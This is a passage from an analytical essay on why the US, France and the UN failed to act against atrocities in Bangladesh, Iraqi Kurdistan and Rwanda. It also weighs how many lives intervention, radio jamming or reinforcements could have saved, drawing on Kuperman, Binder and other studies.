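In December 1970 the Awami League, a party that wanted autonomy for East Pakistan, won 167 of that region's 169 seats in the national assembly, enough for a majority of the whole assembly. General Yahya Khan, the military ruler, postponed the assembly's opening. On 25 March 1971 his army, which was mostly from West Pakistan, began killing Awami League supporters, students and Hindus in the East. About ten million people fled to India over the following months. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred thousand to the three million claimed by Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, the League's leader. No international court has ruled on whether the killings were genocide.

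Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, sent a cable titled "Selective Genocide" on 28 March. The next day Kenneth Keating, the ambassador to India, asked Washington to "promptly, publicly, and prominently deplore" the brutality. According to *Pakistan’s Forgotten Genocide*, a review essay on the crisis, Keating later backed Blood's reports when he visited Washington.

On 6 April, twenty American officials in Dacca sent the dissent now known as the Blood telegram (the text is in the State Department's *Telegram From the Consulate General in Dacca to the Department of State*). They complained that their government had failed to denounce atrocities and was treating the conflict as Pakistan's internal affair, even though "the overworked term genocide" applied to it. Blood thought that he should not sign as head of post, but he added his support. Nine specialists in Washington endorsed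 the telegram the same day, which may be why ADST's *Our Government Has Evidenced Moral Bankruptcy* (2014), from an archive of diplomats' recollections, puts the number of colleagues who supported Blood at 29.

The officials in Dacca also pointed out that the latest American policy paper on Pakistan described US interests there as primarily humanitarian rather than strategic. They did not know that Yahya was carrying messages between President Richard Nixon and the Chinese government, with which the United States had no diplomatic relations. This was one of the main reasons for the policy they opposed, and Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had kept it secret from nearly everyone in the State Department.

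The declassified papers in *The Tilt* (Gandhi, 2002), collected for the National Security Archive, clearly show the Nixon administration putting other interests first. On 28 April Kissinger recommended an approach that would make "the most of the relationship with Yahya". Nixon wrote at the end of the memo, "To all hands: Don't squeeze Yahya at this time". On 10 May he assured a Pakistani delegation that the United States would do nothing to embarrass President Yahya. Kissinger flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing in July, and on 7 August Nixon wrote to Yahya by hand to thank him for arranging the contacts. He wrote that people who wanted a more peaceful world would "forever be in your debt".

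These papers are good evidence because officials wrote them in private at the time, and because the channel to China would have mattered to Nixon even if nobody had been killed in Dacca. They also help explain why Washington refused even to denounce the killings. A denunciation would normally have caused only some diplomatic friction, but in April 1971 friction with Yahya could have closed the route to Beijing.

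The channel to China explains American policy in the spring better than in the autumn. After Kissinger's visit, the American and Chinese governments could exchange messages in Paris and no longer needed Yahya as a courier, but American policy hardly changed. Nixon now worried that a war between India and Pakistan, China's friend, would wreck the new relationship. He was also fond of Yahya. Kissinger told Keating in June that one could not make policy on the basis of this "special feeling", but that it was "a fact of life". Gandhi also cites Nixon's dislike of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi. The need for a courier cannot explain why, when India went to war in December and defeated the Pakistani army, Nixon and Kissinger discussed getting fighter planes to Pakistan through other countries despite a formal ban on American military aid.

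Blood thought that backing Pakistan went against American interests. He expected the Bengalis to win independence and considered it foolish to give up their goodwill for the sake of the likely loser. He was right about who would win, but Nixon cared much more about China than about the goodwill of a future Bangladesh.

### Iraq's Kurds and American rice

Between February and September 1988, Iraqi forces attacked the Kurdish countryside of northern Iraq in a series of offensives called Anfal. They gassed villages, razed thousands of them, and took away and shot tens of thousands of people. Human Rights Watch estimates that they killed 50,000 to 100,000 people. In 2007 an Iraqi court convicted Ali Hassan al-Majid, who directed the campaign, of genocide.

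The United States had leaned towards Iraq for most of its eight-year war with Iran because it feared an Iranian victory. It gave Iraq military intelligence, and the Department of Agriculture guaranteed the bank loans Iraq used to buy American food, so American taxpayers would repay the banks if Iraq did not. By 1988 the guaranteed loans had reached about $1 billion a year, and Iraq was one of the largest foreign buyers of American rice.

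Such interests can also affect what a government is willing to believe. When Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 and killed several thousand people, the State Department condemned the attack but suggested that Iran might have used gas there too. This spread the blame, although the evidence at the time pointed to Iraq.

By early September, refugees in Turkey were describing new gas attacks, and the State Department publicly accused Iraq of using chemical weapons against the Kurds. Peter Galbraith, who worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, drafted the Prevention of Genocide Act, a bill that would have ended the farm credits, stopped exports of sensitive technology and banned imports of Iraqi oil. The Senate passed it unanimously on 9 September, the day after its introduction.

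The Reagan administration called the bill premature, and exporters and members of Congress from farming states attacked it. According to Power's book, an aide to a Louisiana senator accused Galbraith of committing genocide against the state's rice growers. The House of Representatives passed a weaker bill by 388 votes to 16. The two chambers had not agreed on a final text when Congress adjourned in October, so the sanctions never became law.

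Iran and Iraq had stopped fighting on 20 August 1988, so the United States no longer had to worry that sanctions would hand Iran a victory. But it still had trade interests in Iraq and hoped that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, would become a useful partner. In October 1989 President George H. W. Bush signed a directive stating that normal relations with Iraq would serve America's longer-term interests. A month later his administration approved up to $1 billion in new farm credits. Opponents of sanctions also doubted that they would change Saddam's behaviour. By September 1988 sanctions would also have come too late for most of the victims of Anfal, but neither point explains why the government went on subsidising Iraq's food imports.

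In 1991 the United States protected Iraq's Kurds. Saddam's forces had crushed a Kurdish revolt after the Gulf War, and well over a million people fled towards Turkey and Iran. American, British and French troops entered northern Iraq and created a zone the refugees could return to. In the Carnegie Council transcript, Power attributes the difference from 1988 largely to American interests. Turkey, an ally, wanted the refugees off its border and pressed the US Secretary of State, and the United States had just staked its credibility on a war with Saddam.

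The comparison is useful because the killers and the victims were the same in both years, while the American interest had reversed. But other changes make it weaker evidence. By 1991 the coalition had beaten Iraq's army, which made intervention safer, and far more journalists were there to report on the refugees.

### A full agenda in Washington

The United States had no valued partner and hardly any trade to protect in Rwanda, so its inaction there shows that a government can stand by even without such interests at stake. Its officials had little attention to spare. Anthony Lake told Power that he had been "obsessed with Haiti and Bosnia" and that Rwanda was not even a sideshow, which helps to explain why the cabinet never held a meeting solely about Rwanda.

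Senior officials were busy elsewhere, so Rwanda policy fell to people with less authority or other priorities. Richard Clarke, who ran it at the National Security Council, was sceptical of peacekeeping. Colleagues said that Donald Steinberg, who handled Africa there and wanted to do more, lost every argument with him. Joyce Leader, the former deputy head of the embassy in Kigali, was given a back office to write daily summaries and told not to deal directly with her Rwandan contacts. She answered "Send in the troops" when a White House aide once phoned to ask what could be done short of that.

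Mid-level Pentagon officials could block almost any proposal, because only a cabinet member or the president could have overruled them. "Nobody senior was paying any attention to this mess," one official told Power. Wesley Clark, then a general on the Pentagon's planning staff, said that the military would always be the last to want to intervene and that civilians had to tell it to do so.

A shortage of attention works differently from loyalty to an ally. Nixon considered putting pressure on Yahya and decided against it. In 1994, nobody with the authority to approve them seriously considered most of the measures, so each one failed as soon as a more junior official objected. The decision inequality describes such a government poorly because it assumes that someone weighs the two sides.

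Lake's explanation is believable for the first days, but officials could make more time for a crisis when they chose to. While Americans were still in Rwanda, the State Department pinned up a map of the country in its situation room and staffed eight banks of phones. Once the Americans were safe, the subject largely disappeared from senior officials' agendas. A single cabinet-level meeting in three months would have taken little time away from Haiti or Bosnia. Officials gave Rwanda little time partly because they already thought it unimportant, and their subordinates knew this. Power says in the Carnegie Council transcript that warnings before the genocide stopped at the Africa desk, where people assumed their superiors would not want to hear them.

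### Why UN staff feared another failure

The political scientist Michael Barnett worked on Rwanda at the US mission to the United Nations in 1994. In his book *Eyewitness to a Genocide*, he argues that UN officials stood by because of reasoned choices they thought were moral, not out of cynicism or incompetence. He includes himself, recalling in the Carnegie Council transcript that in April 1994 he was probably writing talking points in favour of closing the UN peacekeeping mission. There was no peace to keep, he says, and after Somalia "everyone well understood" that the UN could not risk another failure.

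The reasoning was roughly that the UN had to abandon Rwanda to remain useful elsewhere. The UN had some 70,000 peacekeepers in seventeen missions and a headquarters staff of a few hundred to run them. The US Congress already owed the UN half a billion dollars and was losing patience. If the mission in Rwanda ended in another disaster, Congress might stop paying for peacekeeping altogether, and people in other countries would die without it. Clarke feared much the same.

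Protecting UN peacekeeping is a more respectable motive than protecting rice exports, because peacekeeping is itself a means of saving lives. Someone who expected it to collapse after another failure could sincerely conclude that withdrawal would save more people. But that conclusion depends on how likely the collapse was, and nobody seems to have estimated that. The argument also left out the damage that standing by did to the UN's reputation, which probably lasted longer than the damage from trying and failing would have.

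Out of caution, UN staff had adopted rules about when peacekeeping was proper. The main one was that there must be a peace to keep. These rules directed peacekeepers away from the places in greatest danger. One of Barnett's superiors summed up the result as "If you really need us, we won't be there." However, the rules did spare officials from arguing over each crisis.

It is disputable how much of this was the UN's own doing. *Global Governance and Genocide in Rwanda* (2002), a review of Barnett's book and two others, accepts that the UN was responsible for failing to stop the genocide, but reads the books as also indicting the leaders and citizens of the most powerful states. UN officials feared failure largely because of what Washington might do afterwards, so their concern for the institution cannot explain why Washington was so hostile to the mission.

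### France and its friends in Kigali

France was closer to the Rwandan government than any other Western power. When the Rwandan Patriotic Front invaded from Uganda in October 1990, President François Mitterrand sent troops, and over the next three years France armed and trained President Habyarimana's growing army. Many of the rebels had grown up in English-speaking Uganda, and Mitterrand's advisers saw them as a threat to French influence in Africa. Most of the French soldiers left in December 1993.

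In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron asked the historian Vincent Duclert to lead a commission with access to the French state archives. In its March 2021 report, the commission concluded that France bore heavy and overwhelming responsibilities. It found that Mitterrand and a few military advisers had bypassed the normal chain of command and supported a racist and violent government while ignoring warnings from French officials. In October 1990 René Galinié, the French defence attaché in Kigali, had warned that the rebels' advance could lead Hutu to kill the 500,000 to 700,000 Tutsi inside the country. General Jean Varret, who ran French military cooperation and urged restraint, lost his post in 1993.

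The commission found no proof in the archives that France was complicit, if complicity means a willingness to take part in the genocide. The legal test may be wider. In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice held that an accomplice must at least know of the killers' intent when it gives them aid, and left open whether it must also share that intent. France gave most of its aid before April 1994, so whether it was complicit under that test depends on when the killers formed their intent, what help they received afterwards and what the French government knew by then. A law firm working for the Rwandan government concluded in April 2021 that France had enabled a foreseeable genocide, but did not find that French officials had taken part in the killing.

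France maintained its relationship with the Rwandan government in the first weeks of the genocide, and on 27 April 1994 French leaders received the foreign minister of the government that was carrying it out. In late June France sent a large force to Rwanda, the only Western country to do so before the killing ended. Critics suspected that it meant to rescue its old allies from defeat. France's tie to Rwanda had made its leaders ignore the danger, but it also made them more willing than others to send soldiers.

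France illustrates why governments with influence may not use it. A government usually has influence over killers or their suppliers because of a relationship it values, so the governments best placed to apply pressure often have the most to lose by it. Britain's ties to the United Arab Emirates raise the question of whether it held back for the same reason over El Fasher.

### When "interests" explain nothing

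The evidence that great powers stop atrocities only where they have an interest in doing so often comes close to a tautology, as Gilligan and Stedman argue in *Where Do the Peacekeepers Go?*. Writers conclude that a power had an interest if it intervened and had none if it stayed away, so no case could count against the theory. The theory explains even less when applied to UN missions, because each permanent member of the Security Council can veto a mission, and every mission that exists therefore has their consent by law.

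The word "interest" can also be defined so broadly that it includes a government's wish to end a massacre, and then no action could disprove the claim that governments follow their interests. Council votes provide little evidence of governments' motives, because members mostly wait to put a resolution to the vote until they expect it to pass, and by then their disagreements are no longer visible.

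Evidence of an interest has to come from somewhere other than the decision the interest is meant to explain. It can be a private document, like Nixon's note about Yahya. But officials learn to write in terms of national interest because their superiors take it seriously, so a memo may overstate how much an interest mattered. Evidence can also be a figure that doesn't depend on the decision, such as the value of a government's farm credits. The best evidence is a change in the interest followed by a change in policy, as with the Kurds between 1988 and 1991.

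Gilligan and Stedman studied 60 civil wars that began or were still going on after 1988, in which the UN launched 19 missions. They estimated how quickly the UN would intervene in each war. The country's raw material exports made no difference, and neither did having once been a colony of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. These results are evidence against the view that peacekeeping is a form of imperialism.

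The number of deaths made a large difference. In the model, a typical African war that had gone on for ten years without a mission had about a 1 per cent chance of getting one that year. With about 630,000 more deaths, the chance was almost 50 per cent. The size of the government's army mattered even more. Reducing it from 246,000 soldiers to 100,000 raised the chance in the ninth year from about 1 per cent to near certainty. These estimates are based on only 19 missions, so the exact figures are probably unreliable, but the direction of the effects is clear.

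The speed of UN intervention also depended on location. Cambodia's civil war went on for thirteen years before the UN intervened. The model predicts that the UN would have intervened in less than a year if the same war had been in Africa, and in about four months if it had been in Europe. The faster response in Europe could reflect the Western powers' security interests, but it could equally reflect demand at home, since Europeans see more news about European wars and the victims are more likely to have relatives who vote there. The bias against Asia is harder to explain by interests, since the great powers had many there. Gilligan and Stedman suggest that Asian governments may have been better able to refuse a mission.

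### Thirty-one crises compared

Martin Binder, in *Paths to intervention*, looked for combinations of causes rather than the effect of each one alone. He compared the Security Council's responses to 31 major humanitarian crises between 1991 and 2004 and asked which of five conditions were present:

- great suffering, measured by deaths and by people displaced inside the country
- harm to neighbouring countries, such as refugee flows or cross-border fighting
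- a target state able to resist, because of a large army or a powerful ally
- earlier involvement by international institutions, which had already spent money and prestige on the crisis
- heavy newspaper coverage in the United States, Britain and France

He gave each crisis a score from 0 to 1 on every condition and on the Council's response. A military intervention scores 1 and complete inaction 0. Anything above 0.5 counts as strong, which means that the Council used sanctions, peacekeepers with authority to use force, or military action. A few of the scores show how different the crises were:

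| Crisis | Suffering | Harm to neighbours | Ability to resist | Earlier involvement | Media | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, 1992–95 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Rwanda, 1993–94 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Darfur, 2003–04 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Northern Uganda, 1994–2004 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

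A combination's score is the lowest score among its parts. Rwanda scores 1 for suffering, 1 for harm to neighbours and 0.8 for earlier involvement, so it scores 0.8 for the combination. The combination counts as enough to produce a strong response if, across all the crises, its score almost never exceeds the score for the response. Rwanda fits this pattern because its response score is 1.

Two combinations of conditions passed this test. The Council acted strongly when great suffering and substantial earlier involvement coincided with either harm to neighbouring countries or a target state too weak to resist. These combinations account for 11 of the 13 strong responses. The exceptions are Kosovo, where the suffering was small compared with the other crises, and Angola in the early 1990s, where the UN had only a small observer mission before it imposed sanctions. Newspaper coverage was not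 decisive, since strong responses came both with and without it.

Weak responses were somewhat harder to explain. Binder accounts for 14 of the 18. In all 14 the state was able to resist, but that was not enough by itself. In addition, either international institutions had little earlier involvement, or both the suffering and the harm to neighbours were limited. One of these cases is Chechnya, where Russia could veto any Security Council action. Binder cannot explain the other four, which include northern Uganda, where rebels and the army displaced a huge number of people and the conflict spread across borders. By his scores, the state was fairly weak, with neither a strong army nor a powerful ally to prevent intervention, but the UN still provided little more than humanitarian aid.

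These results are hard to apply to the decision inequality because Binder's measure of the ability to resist combines several explanations. A large army threatens the lives of the soldiers sent against it and makes success less likely, while intervening against a state with a powerful ally would damage relations with that ally. The study shows that such obstacles matter together, but not which of them kept the Council from acting.

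Rwanda's score is a bigger problem. Binder records only the strongest measure the Council took in each crisis, so Rwanda gets the highest possible mark because the Council authorised the French operation on 22 June 1994. The Council's April vote to withdraw most of the peacekeepers does not lower the score. The worst failure of the decade is therefore counted among the successes that make up the 85 per cent. Whatever led the Council to act in the eleventh week of the genocide cannot explain why it did so little in the first ten.

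Rwanda also suggests that earlier involvement doesn't always encourage action. Binder argues in *Why Does UN Humanitarian Intervention Remain Selective?* that the UN escalated in Bosnia partly to protect what it had already invested there. In Rwanda, officials pulled out because they feared for the UN's reputation.

The same article applies the explanation to later crises. The explanation fits Côte d'Ivoire, where the Council authorised force after the disputed election of 2010, and Syria, where Russia and China protected the government. Libya in 2011 is an exception. Both routes to a strong response include earlier involvement, but the Council authorised military action in Libya although the UN had invested little there beforehand.

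### Do humanitarian motives win on average?

Some statistical studies reflect better on governments. *What determines US humanitarian intervention?* (Choi, 2013) used data on 153 countries from 1981 to 2005 to test whether human rights violations or national interests such as oil better explained when the United States used force in humanitarian crises. The results favoured the humanitarian explanation, even after allowing for democracy and media coverage.

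In 2012, Kyle Beardsley and Holger Schmidt reached a similar conclusion about the UN. According to Binder's summary of their study, the severity of a crisis and the danger of escalation explained the extent of UN involvement better than the five permanent members' own interests. But they studied only crises between states, and most genocides happen within a single state.

These findings are compatible with the cases of 1971, 1988 and 1994. A government can be more likely to act as the suffering grows and still stand by most of the time. Only 13 of Binder's 31 crises led to a strong response, although all were severe. The case histories are biased toward inaction, because people write books about the genocides that governments ignored. They can show that an interest decided policy in one place, but not how often that happens.

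The statistics also cover only measurable interests. Oil, colonies and army size are easy to count, but private promises and secret channels are not. For example, a researcher who relied on the American government's policy paper of March 1971 would have recorded American interests in Pakistan as mainly humanitarian.

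## Would action have saved many lives?

A government has a good excuse for not acting if it could not have helped. In terms of the decision inequality, it is claiming that s, the number of lives a measure would save, was small. Kuperman (2001) makes this argument about Rwanda in the most detail, in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*. He calls it a myth that a small force could have prevented most of the killing, and mainly disputes Dallaire's claim that 5,000 well-equipped soldiers would have been enough.

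### Kuperman's airlift

Kuperman first published his calculation in the 2000 article that Des Forges attacked. It goes like this:

1. To stop the killing everywhere, the United States needs about 13,500 soldiers. Of these, 2,000 separate the two armies in Kigali, 3,000 police the city, 1,000 end the fighting in the north, 1,500 stand in reserve and 6,000 go to the countryside.
2. With its vehicles and 200 helicopters, this force weighs 26,550 tons.
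3. Rwanda has no coast, so everything has to come by air. At 800 tons a day, which Kuperman calls optimistic, the airlift takes 33 days. Delays at the start bring the total to about 40.
4. The first troops can act sooner. Army Rangers seize Kigali airport after four days, and within two weeks there are enough soldiers to police the capital. Large-scale killing in the countryside stops 25 to 35 days after the order.
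5. Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide before about 20 April. If he gives the order that day, the large massacres end between 15 and 25 May.
6. About 650,000 Tutsi lived in Rwanda before the genocide and 150,000 survived it. With the intervention, 275,000 survive. The force therefore saves 125,000 of the 500,000 who died.

Kuperman also considered two smaller operations. One would have kept American soldiers out of the areas where the two armies were fighting. The other would have used only aircraft based in neighbouring countries, for example to keep the main roads open for people fleeing. He estimated that five helicopters in the air at a time could pass over each stretch of Rwanda's 600 miles of paved road about once an hour.

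| Operation | Soldiers | Large-scale killing ends | Tutsi saved | Share of the dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 13,500 | 15–25 May | 125,000 | 25% |
| South and west only | 6,000 | 11 May, in that zone | 100,000 | 20% |
| Aircraft only | None on the ground | No date given | 75,000 | 15% |

The last estimate is the weakest, because Kuperman simply assumes that aircraft would have prevented half of the 150,000 deaths still to come. The middle option would have saved four-fifths as many people as the largest, with fewer than half the soldiers. Its troops would have stayed out of the war and started work sooner in the area where most Tutsi lived.

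These numbers are low only compared with preventing the genocide altogether. With the values from the earlier example (q = 0.8 and w = 0.001), saving 125,000 people is worth losing 100 of the government's own citizens. Kuperman never argued that a partial rescue was not worth attempting.

### What if the order had come on 8 April?

Des Forges objected that the calculation starts too late, because American officials already knew by 8 April who was killing whom. Moving the order back twelve days moves every later date with it:

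| Step | Order on 20 April | Order on 8 April |
|---|---|---|
| Rangers seize Kigali airport | 24 April | 12 April |
| Enough troops to police Kigali | 4 May | 22 April |
| Large-scale killing in the countryside stops | 15–25 May | 3–13 May |
| Airlift complete | 30 May | 18 May |

The killing outpaced both deployment schedules. Kuperman estimates that about 250,000 Tutsi were dead by 21 April and 350,000 by the end of the month. Even with the earlier order, most of the soldiers meant for the countryside would have arrived after the worst massacres. They could have saved at most the 150,000 people who died later, only 25,000 more than in his original estimate. To stop the rural killing by 21 April, Clinton would have had to give the order in the second half of March, before the genocide began.

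If soldiers had to reach the villages to stop the killing there, the date of the order to intervene matters less than it first seems. If controlling Kigali would have been enough, an order on 8 April could have saved up to 250,000 people, half of those who died.

Kuperman thinks control of the capital would not have been enough to stop the killing. The organisers were already guilty of genocide and had little to gain by stopping halfway, so he expects that news of an intervention would have made them hurry to kill the remaining witnesses. Militias did this ahead of the rebels' advance. Human Rights Watch's *Ignoring Genocide* disagrees, arguing that Rwanda was so centralised that no one could have kept the campaign going once foreign troops had broken the command in Kigali.

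Kuperman's own history of the killing partly supports the second view. In Butare, in the south, a Tutsi prefect kept the peace until the government removed him on 18 April, and tens of thousands of people died over the next few days. Gitarama, in the centre, largely held out until government forces arrived. The killing in those two prefectures depended on pressure from the national government, which decided to apply it only on 16 April. Its leaders might have hesitated if American soldiers had been at Kigali airport from the 12th.

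In much of the rest of the country, militias had begun attacking on 7 April. Tutsi gathered in churches, schools and stadiums, where they often threw stones to hold off crowds armed with machetes. After about a week, small numbers of soldiers and police arrived with grenades and rifles and broke their defence. A few armed guards might have saved many of these places, but no force from abroad could have reached them all in a week.

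### The troops already in Kigali

Des Forges also thought the airlift was irrelevant, because soldiers who could have deterred the killers were already in Kigali. Besides the 900 or so French and Belgian evacuation troops, there were about 80 Italians, and UNAMIR had 440 Belgians and about 200 Ghanaians in the city. The US had 300 marines waiting in Burundi, less than half an hour away by air. Human Rights Watch estimates that the Rwandan army had up to 7,000 soldiers in Kigali, of whom only about 2,000 were a serious force. About 2,000 militiamen with little training helped the army.

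General Christian Quesnot, who headed military affairs for the French presidency, thought that 2,000 to 2,500 determined soldiers could have stopped the massacres. Dallaire believed that his peacekeepers and the evacuation troops together could have done it easily, as did Luc Marchal, the Belgian who commanded the peacekeepers in Kigali. These men knew the forces involved, but they also had a motive to believe they could have succeeded if their superiors had let them try.

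One incident suggests how the killers might have reacted to force. On 7 April a crowd of Rwandan soldiers and militiamen trapped Belgian peacekeepers outside a stadium. After about two hours the Belgians opened fire. Fifteen Rwandans died, the rest fled, and the crowd caused no more trouble in the area for 24 hours.

Kuperman replied that Hutu forces in Kigali outnumbered the evacuation troops five to one. Half of the evacuation troops would have had to guard the airport and the assembly points. The rebels had also threatened to attack the troops if they stayed, although Human Rights Watch doubts that the rebels would have fought soldiers who were protecting Tutsi. Even if the violence in Kigali had stopped, the troops had no way to move quickly into the countryside, where about 95 per cent of Rwandans lived.

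UNAMIR was also short of ammunition and had fuel for two or three days. Its largest contingent in the city, more than 900 soldiers from Bangladesh, refused even to open the stadium gate to the trapped Belgians. Tripodi nevertheless argues that UNAMIR alone could have stopped the genocide, and that its commanders lacked determination and professional experience more than they lacked men or ammunition. That is hard to believe when so many of its soldiers would not obey orders under fire. A combined force could probably have protected many more people in Kigali, but it is much less certain that it could have ended the killing elsewhere.

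Des Forges thought that firm condemnation from abroad could have influenced the organisers too. Her evidence comes from the Hôtel des Mille Collines in Kigali, where hundreds of threatened people had taken shelter. On the morning of 23 April a lieutenant gave the manager half an hour to make them all leave. The manager and some of the guests telephoned influential people abroad, and before the time was up a police colonel arrived and sent the lieutenant away. On 13 May the French foreign ministry received a fax warning of another attack, but the attack never came. Nobody who sheltered at the hotel was killed there.

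Kuperman answered that massacres had continued for three months despite repeated condemnation and sanctions. But hardly anyone had tried strong censure early. The Security Council imposed its arms embargo only in the sixth week. According to Human Rights Watch's *Acknowledging Genocide*, no major donor publicly threatened to cut off future aid to a government guilty of genocide. When Rwanda's foreign minister defended the killings before the Council on 16 May, the delegates of nine countries replied vaguely. Still, the hotel is weak evidence for the rest of Rwanda, because it belonged to a Belgian airline and had working telephones, and the killers gave up little by sparing a few hundred people whom foreigners were watching.

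### The peacekeepers who stayed

The roughly 500 peacekeepers who stayed after the Security Council's vote of 21 April provide better evidence, because they show what a small force achieved without an airlift. They protected more than 15,000 people at the Amahoro stadium and posted guards at the King Faisal hospital, where there were another 5,000 to 6,000. Power puts the total across all UN positions at about 25,000, or around 50 people for each soldier.

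Kuperman writes that the vast majority of the Tutsi at sites with foreign witnesses were still alive at the end of April. But at the École Technique Officielle, most people died within hours of the Belgians' departure.

The peacekeepers did not protect everyone who sheltered with them. Hutu leaders came to some sites with lists of names, took people away on a pretext and killed them. Peacekeepers who were closing a post sometimes forced people out of the gates to their deaths. The soldiers also can't be credited with saving everyone who survived at their posts, because the rebels soon held the part of the city where the stadium and the hospital stood.

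Kuperman argues that the killers held back because they wanted to avoid provoking an intervention, and that they would have lost this motive as soon as a Western government announced one. If so, a few hundred peacekeepers may have protected people partly because no larger force was coming. That is a reason for caution about sending an army, but not for withdrawing the soldiers already there.

### How much did hate radio matter?

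The refusal to jam Radio Mille Collines increased the death toll only if the station's broadcasts led more people to kill. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated their effect by comparing villages where the signal was strong with villages where hills blocked it. Reception depended largely on chance features of the terrain, so other causes of violence should have been similar in both groups. He measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted, about 509,000.

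In villages where reception was one standard deviation better, 12 to 13 per cent more people took part. Another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 per cent of the total, to Radio Mille Collines. About 6,000 people joined militia violence because of reception in their own village. Reception in neighbouring villages led about 16,000 to join, probably because militiamen who had heard the broadcasts recruited others in person.

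The political scientist Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, had earlier found a smaller effect. A radio technician testified that the station's two transmitters reached only Kigali, a few areas nearby and part of the west. The genocide, however, happened almost everywhere in Rwanda. Straus tried four guesses about the station's range, and none matched when killing began in different districts. The international tribunal listed about ten cases in which attacks followed a broadcast, and even 200 such cases would be a small fraction of the total. He concluded that the radio had a "marginal but real impact", and *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) repeats that judgement.

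Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, criticises the 10 per cent estimate. He argues that people in a village with a signal did not necessarily listen. When he tested the model on villages he had left out of the calculation, reception data did not improve its predictions.

Jamming the radio could have been worthwhile even if it had only a small effect. About 150,000 people died after late April. If the radio was responsible for a tenth of those deaths, silencing it would have saved 15,000 people. That estimate is probably too high, since the station had already been broadcasting for nine months and fewer participants does not mean proportionally fewer victims. But on the earlier figures, the flights would have been worth their price if they saved more than 300 people, a fiftieth of that estimate.

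### Reinforcements before April

Kuperman concedes that the stronger UNAMIR Belgium asked for in January and February 1994 would have had a good chance of averting the genocide. The force would have gained about 3,500 well-equipped soldiers and permission to seize weapons without consulting the Rwandan police. It would then have had 16 soldiers for every thousand people in Kigali, and such ratios have been enough to put down serious disorder in the past. The mission needed the Rwandan government's consent, which Kuperman thinks it would have received because opposition moderates still dominated the cabinet. The United States and Britain blocked the proposal before it came to a vote.

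Half-measures did not work. On 4 February, UN headquarters allowed Dallaire to search for weapons but required him to work with the Rwandan police, who warned the extremists. By mid-March his soldiers had found only 16 weapons and 100 grenades.

The force could also have had a wider task from the start. Dorn and colleagues note that the 1993 peace agreement provided for a neutral force that would trace hidden weapons and neutralise armed gangs throughout the country. The Security Council reduced the task to helping with security in Kigali.

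If Kuperman is right, governments missed their best opportunity before most of them were paying attention. In February they were less sure that a genocide was coming, but they could have saved far more people with far fewer soldiers. Waiting for certainty raises q, but s can fall faster. If reinforcement was certain to prevent the genocide, a government that saw a one-in-four chance of 500,000 deaths in February had as much to gain by acting as a government that was completely sure on 20 April, when an army could save 125,000. If reinforcement had only an even chance of working, the government would have needed to see a one-in-two chance of genocide in February.

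### Does the hope of rescue cause massacres?

Kuperman also argues that humanitarian intervention in general creates what economists would call moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else will bear some of the consequences. If rebels expect foreign governments to rescue a persecuted group, they may refuse a compromise, or even provoke attacks on their own people to bring the rescuers in. He accuses the Bosnian government and the Kosovo Liberation Army of doing this. Hashim Thaçi, a leader of the Kosovo rebels, later told the BBC that they had known their attacks would bring retaliation against civilians.

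Des Forges replied that this had nothing to do with Rwanda's Tutsi civilians, who were not a party to the war. The weaker side in that war was the government that was murdering them. The rebels' behaviour supports her. Within a week of the first killings, they told the French and Belgian troops to leave within 60 hours or risk attack, which suggests they were not trying to attract a rescue.

Moral hazard may be a real danger in other wars, but its strength depends on how likely rebels think a rescue is. By Gilligan and Stedman's estimates, even a UN mission was usually very unlikely in Africa, so it would be reckless to start a war in the hope of one. The argument also applies mainly to force that helps one side win. Rebels gain much less from visas for refugees or guards outside hospitals.

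### Could the money save more people elsewhere?

The political scientist Benjamin Valentino argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2011 that even a successful intervention may be a poor way to save lives. The American operation in Somalia cost about $7 billion and probably saved between 10,000 and 25,000 people, so each life saved cost $280,000 to $700,000. A measles vaccination campaign saved lives for about $224 each.

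Intervening in Rwanda would have cost less per life saved than intervening in Somalia did. If the largest operation Kuperman considered had also cost $7 billion, it would have saved 125,000 lives at $56,000 each. That is still 250 times the cost of saving a child from measles. The peacekeepers who stayed in Rwanda saved lives at a much lower cost. If each of the 500 cost $50,000 for the three months, the total was $25 million. If half of the 25,000 people at their posts would otherwise have died, the cost was $2,000 per life saved.

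Valentino's comparison is a good reason to prefer cheap measures and to spend more on vaccines. It would justify inaction only if governments had spent the money they saved on something better, and nobody in 1994 proposed spending it on measles campaigns. Inaction also cost money. Donors spent about $1.4 billion on relief for Rwandans between April and December 1994, although much of that went to Hutu who had fled the rebels' victory and might have fled even if governments had intervened.

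### The bombing of Auschwitz

A similar dispute about feasibility has gone on for decades over Auschwitz. In June 1944 Jewish organisations asked the United States to bomb the railways carrying Hungary's Jews to the camp, and later requests included the gas chambers. John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, refused, writing that such raids would divert aircraft from decisive operations elsewhere and probably do little good. On 20 August, 127 American bombers attacked a factory less than five miles from the gas chambers.

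The historian David Wyman argued in 1978 that the same aircraft could have destroyed the gas chambers. Critics such as James Kitchens answered that heavy bombers were too inaccurate to hit these small buildings without killing many prisoners nearby. The Germans also repaired bombed railway lines quickly. The main deportations from Hungary stopped on 9 July, and by then most of the more than 400,000 deportees were dead. But the Germans gassed tens of thousands of other people at Auschwitz between then and November, so a successful raid that summer could still have saved lives.

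McCloy may have been right about the bombs, but his department had not studied whether a raid could work. It relied on its rule from earlier that year against using combat forces for rescue.

### Did officials refuse because they thought it hopeless?

Kuperman's work bears on whether a measure would have worked, not on whether officials refused it because they had concluded that it would not. He published his timetable six years after the genocide, so no official could have relied on it in April 1994.

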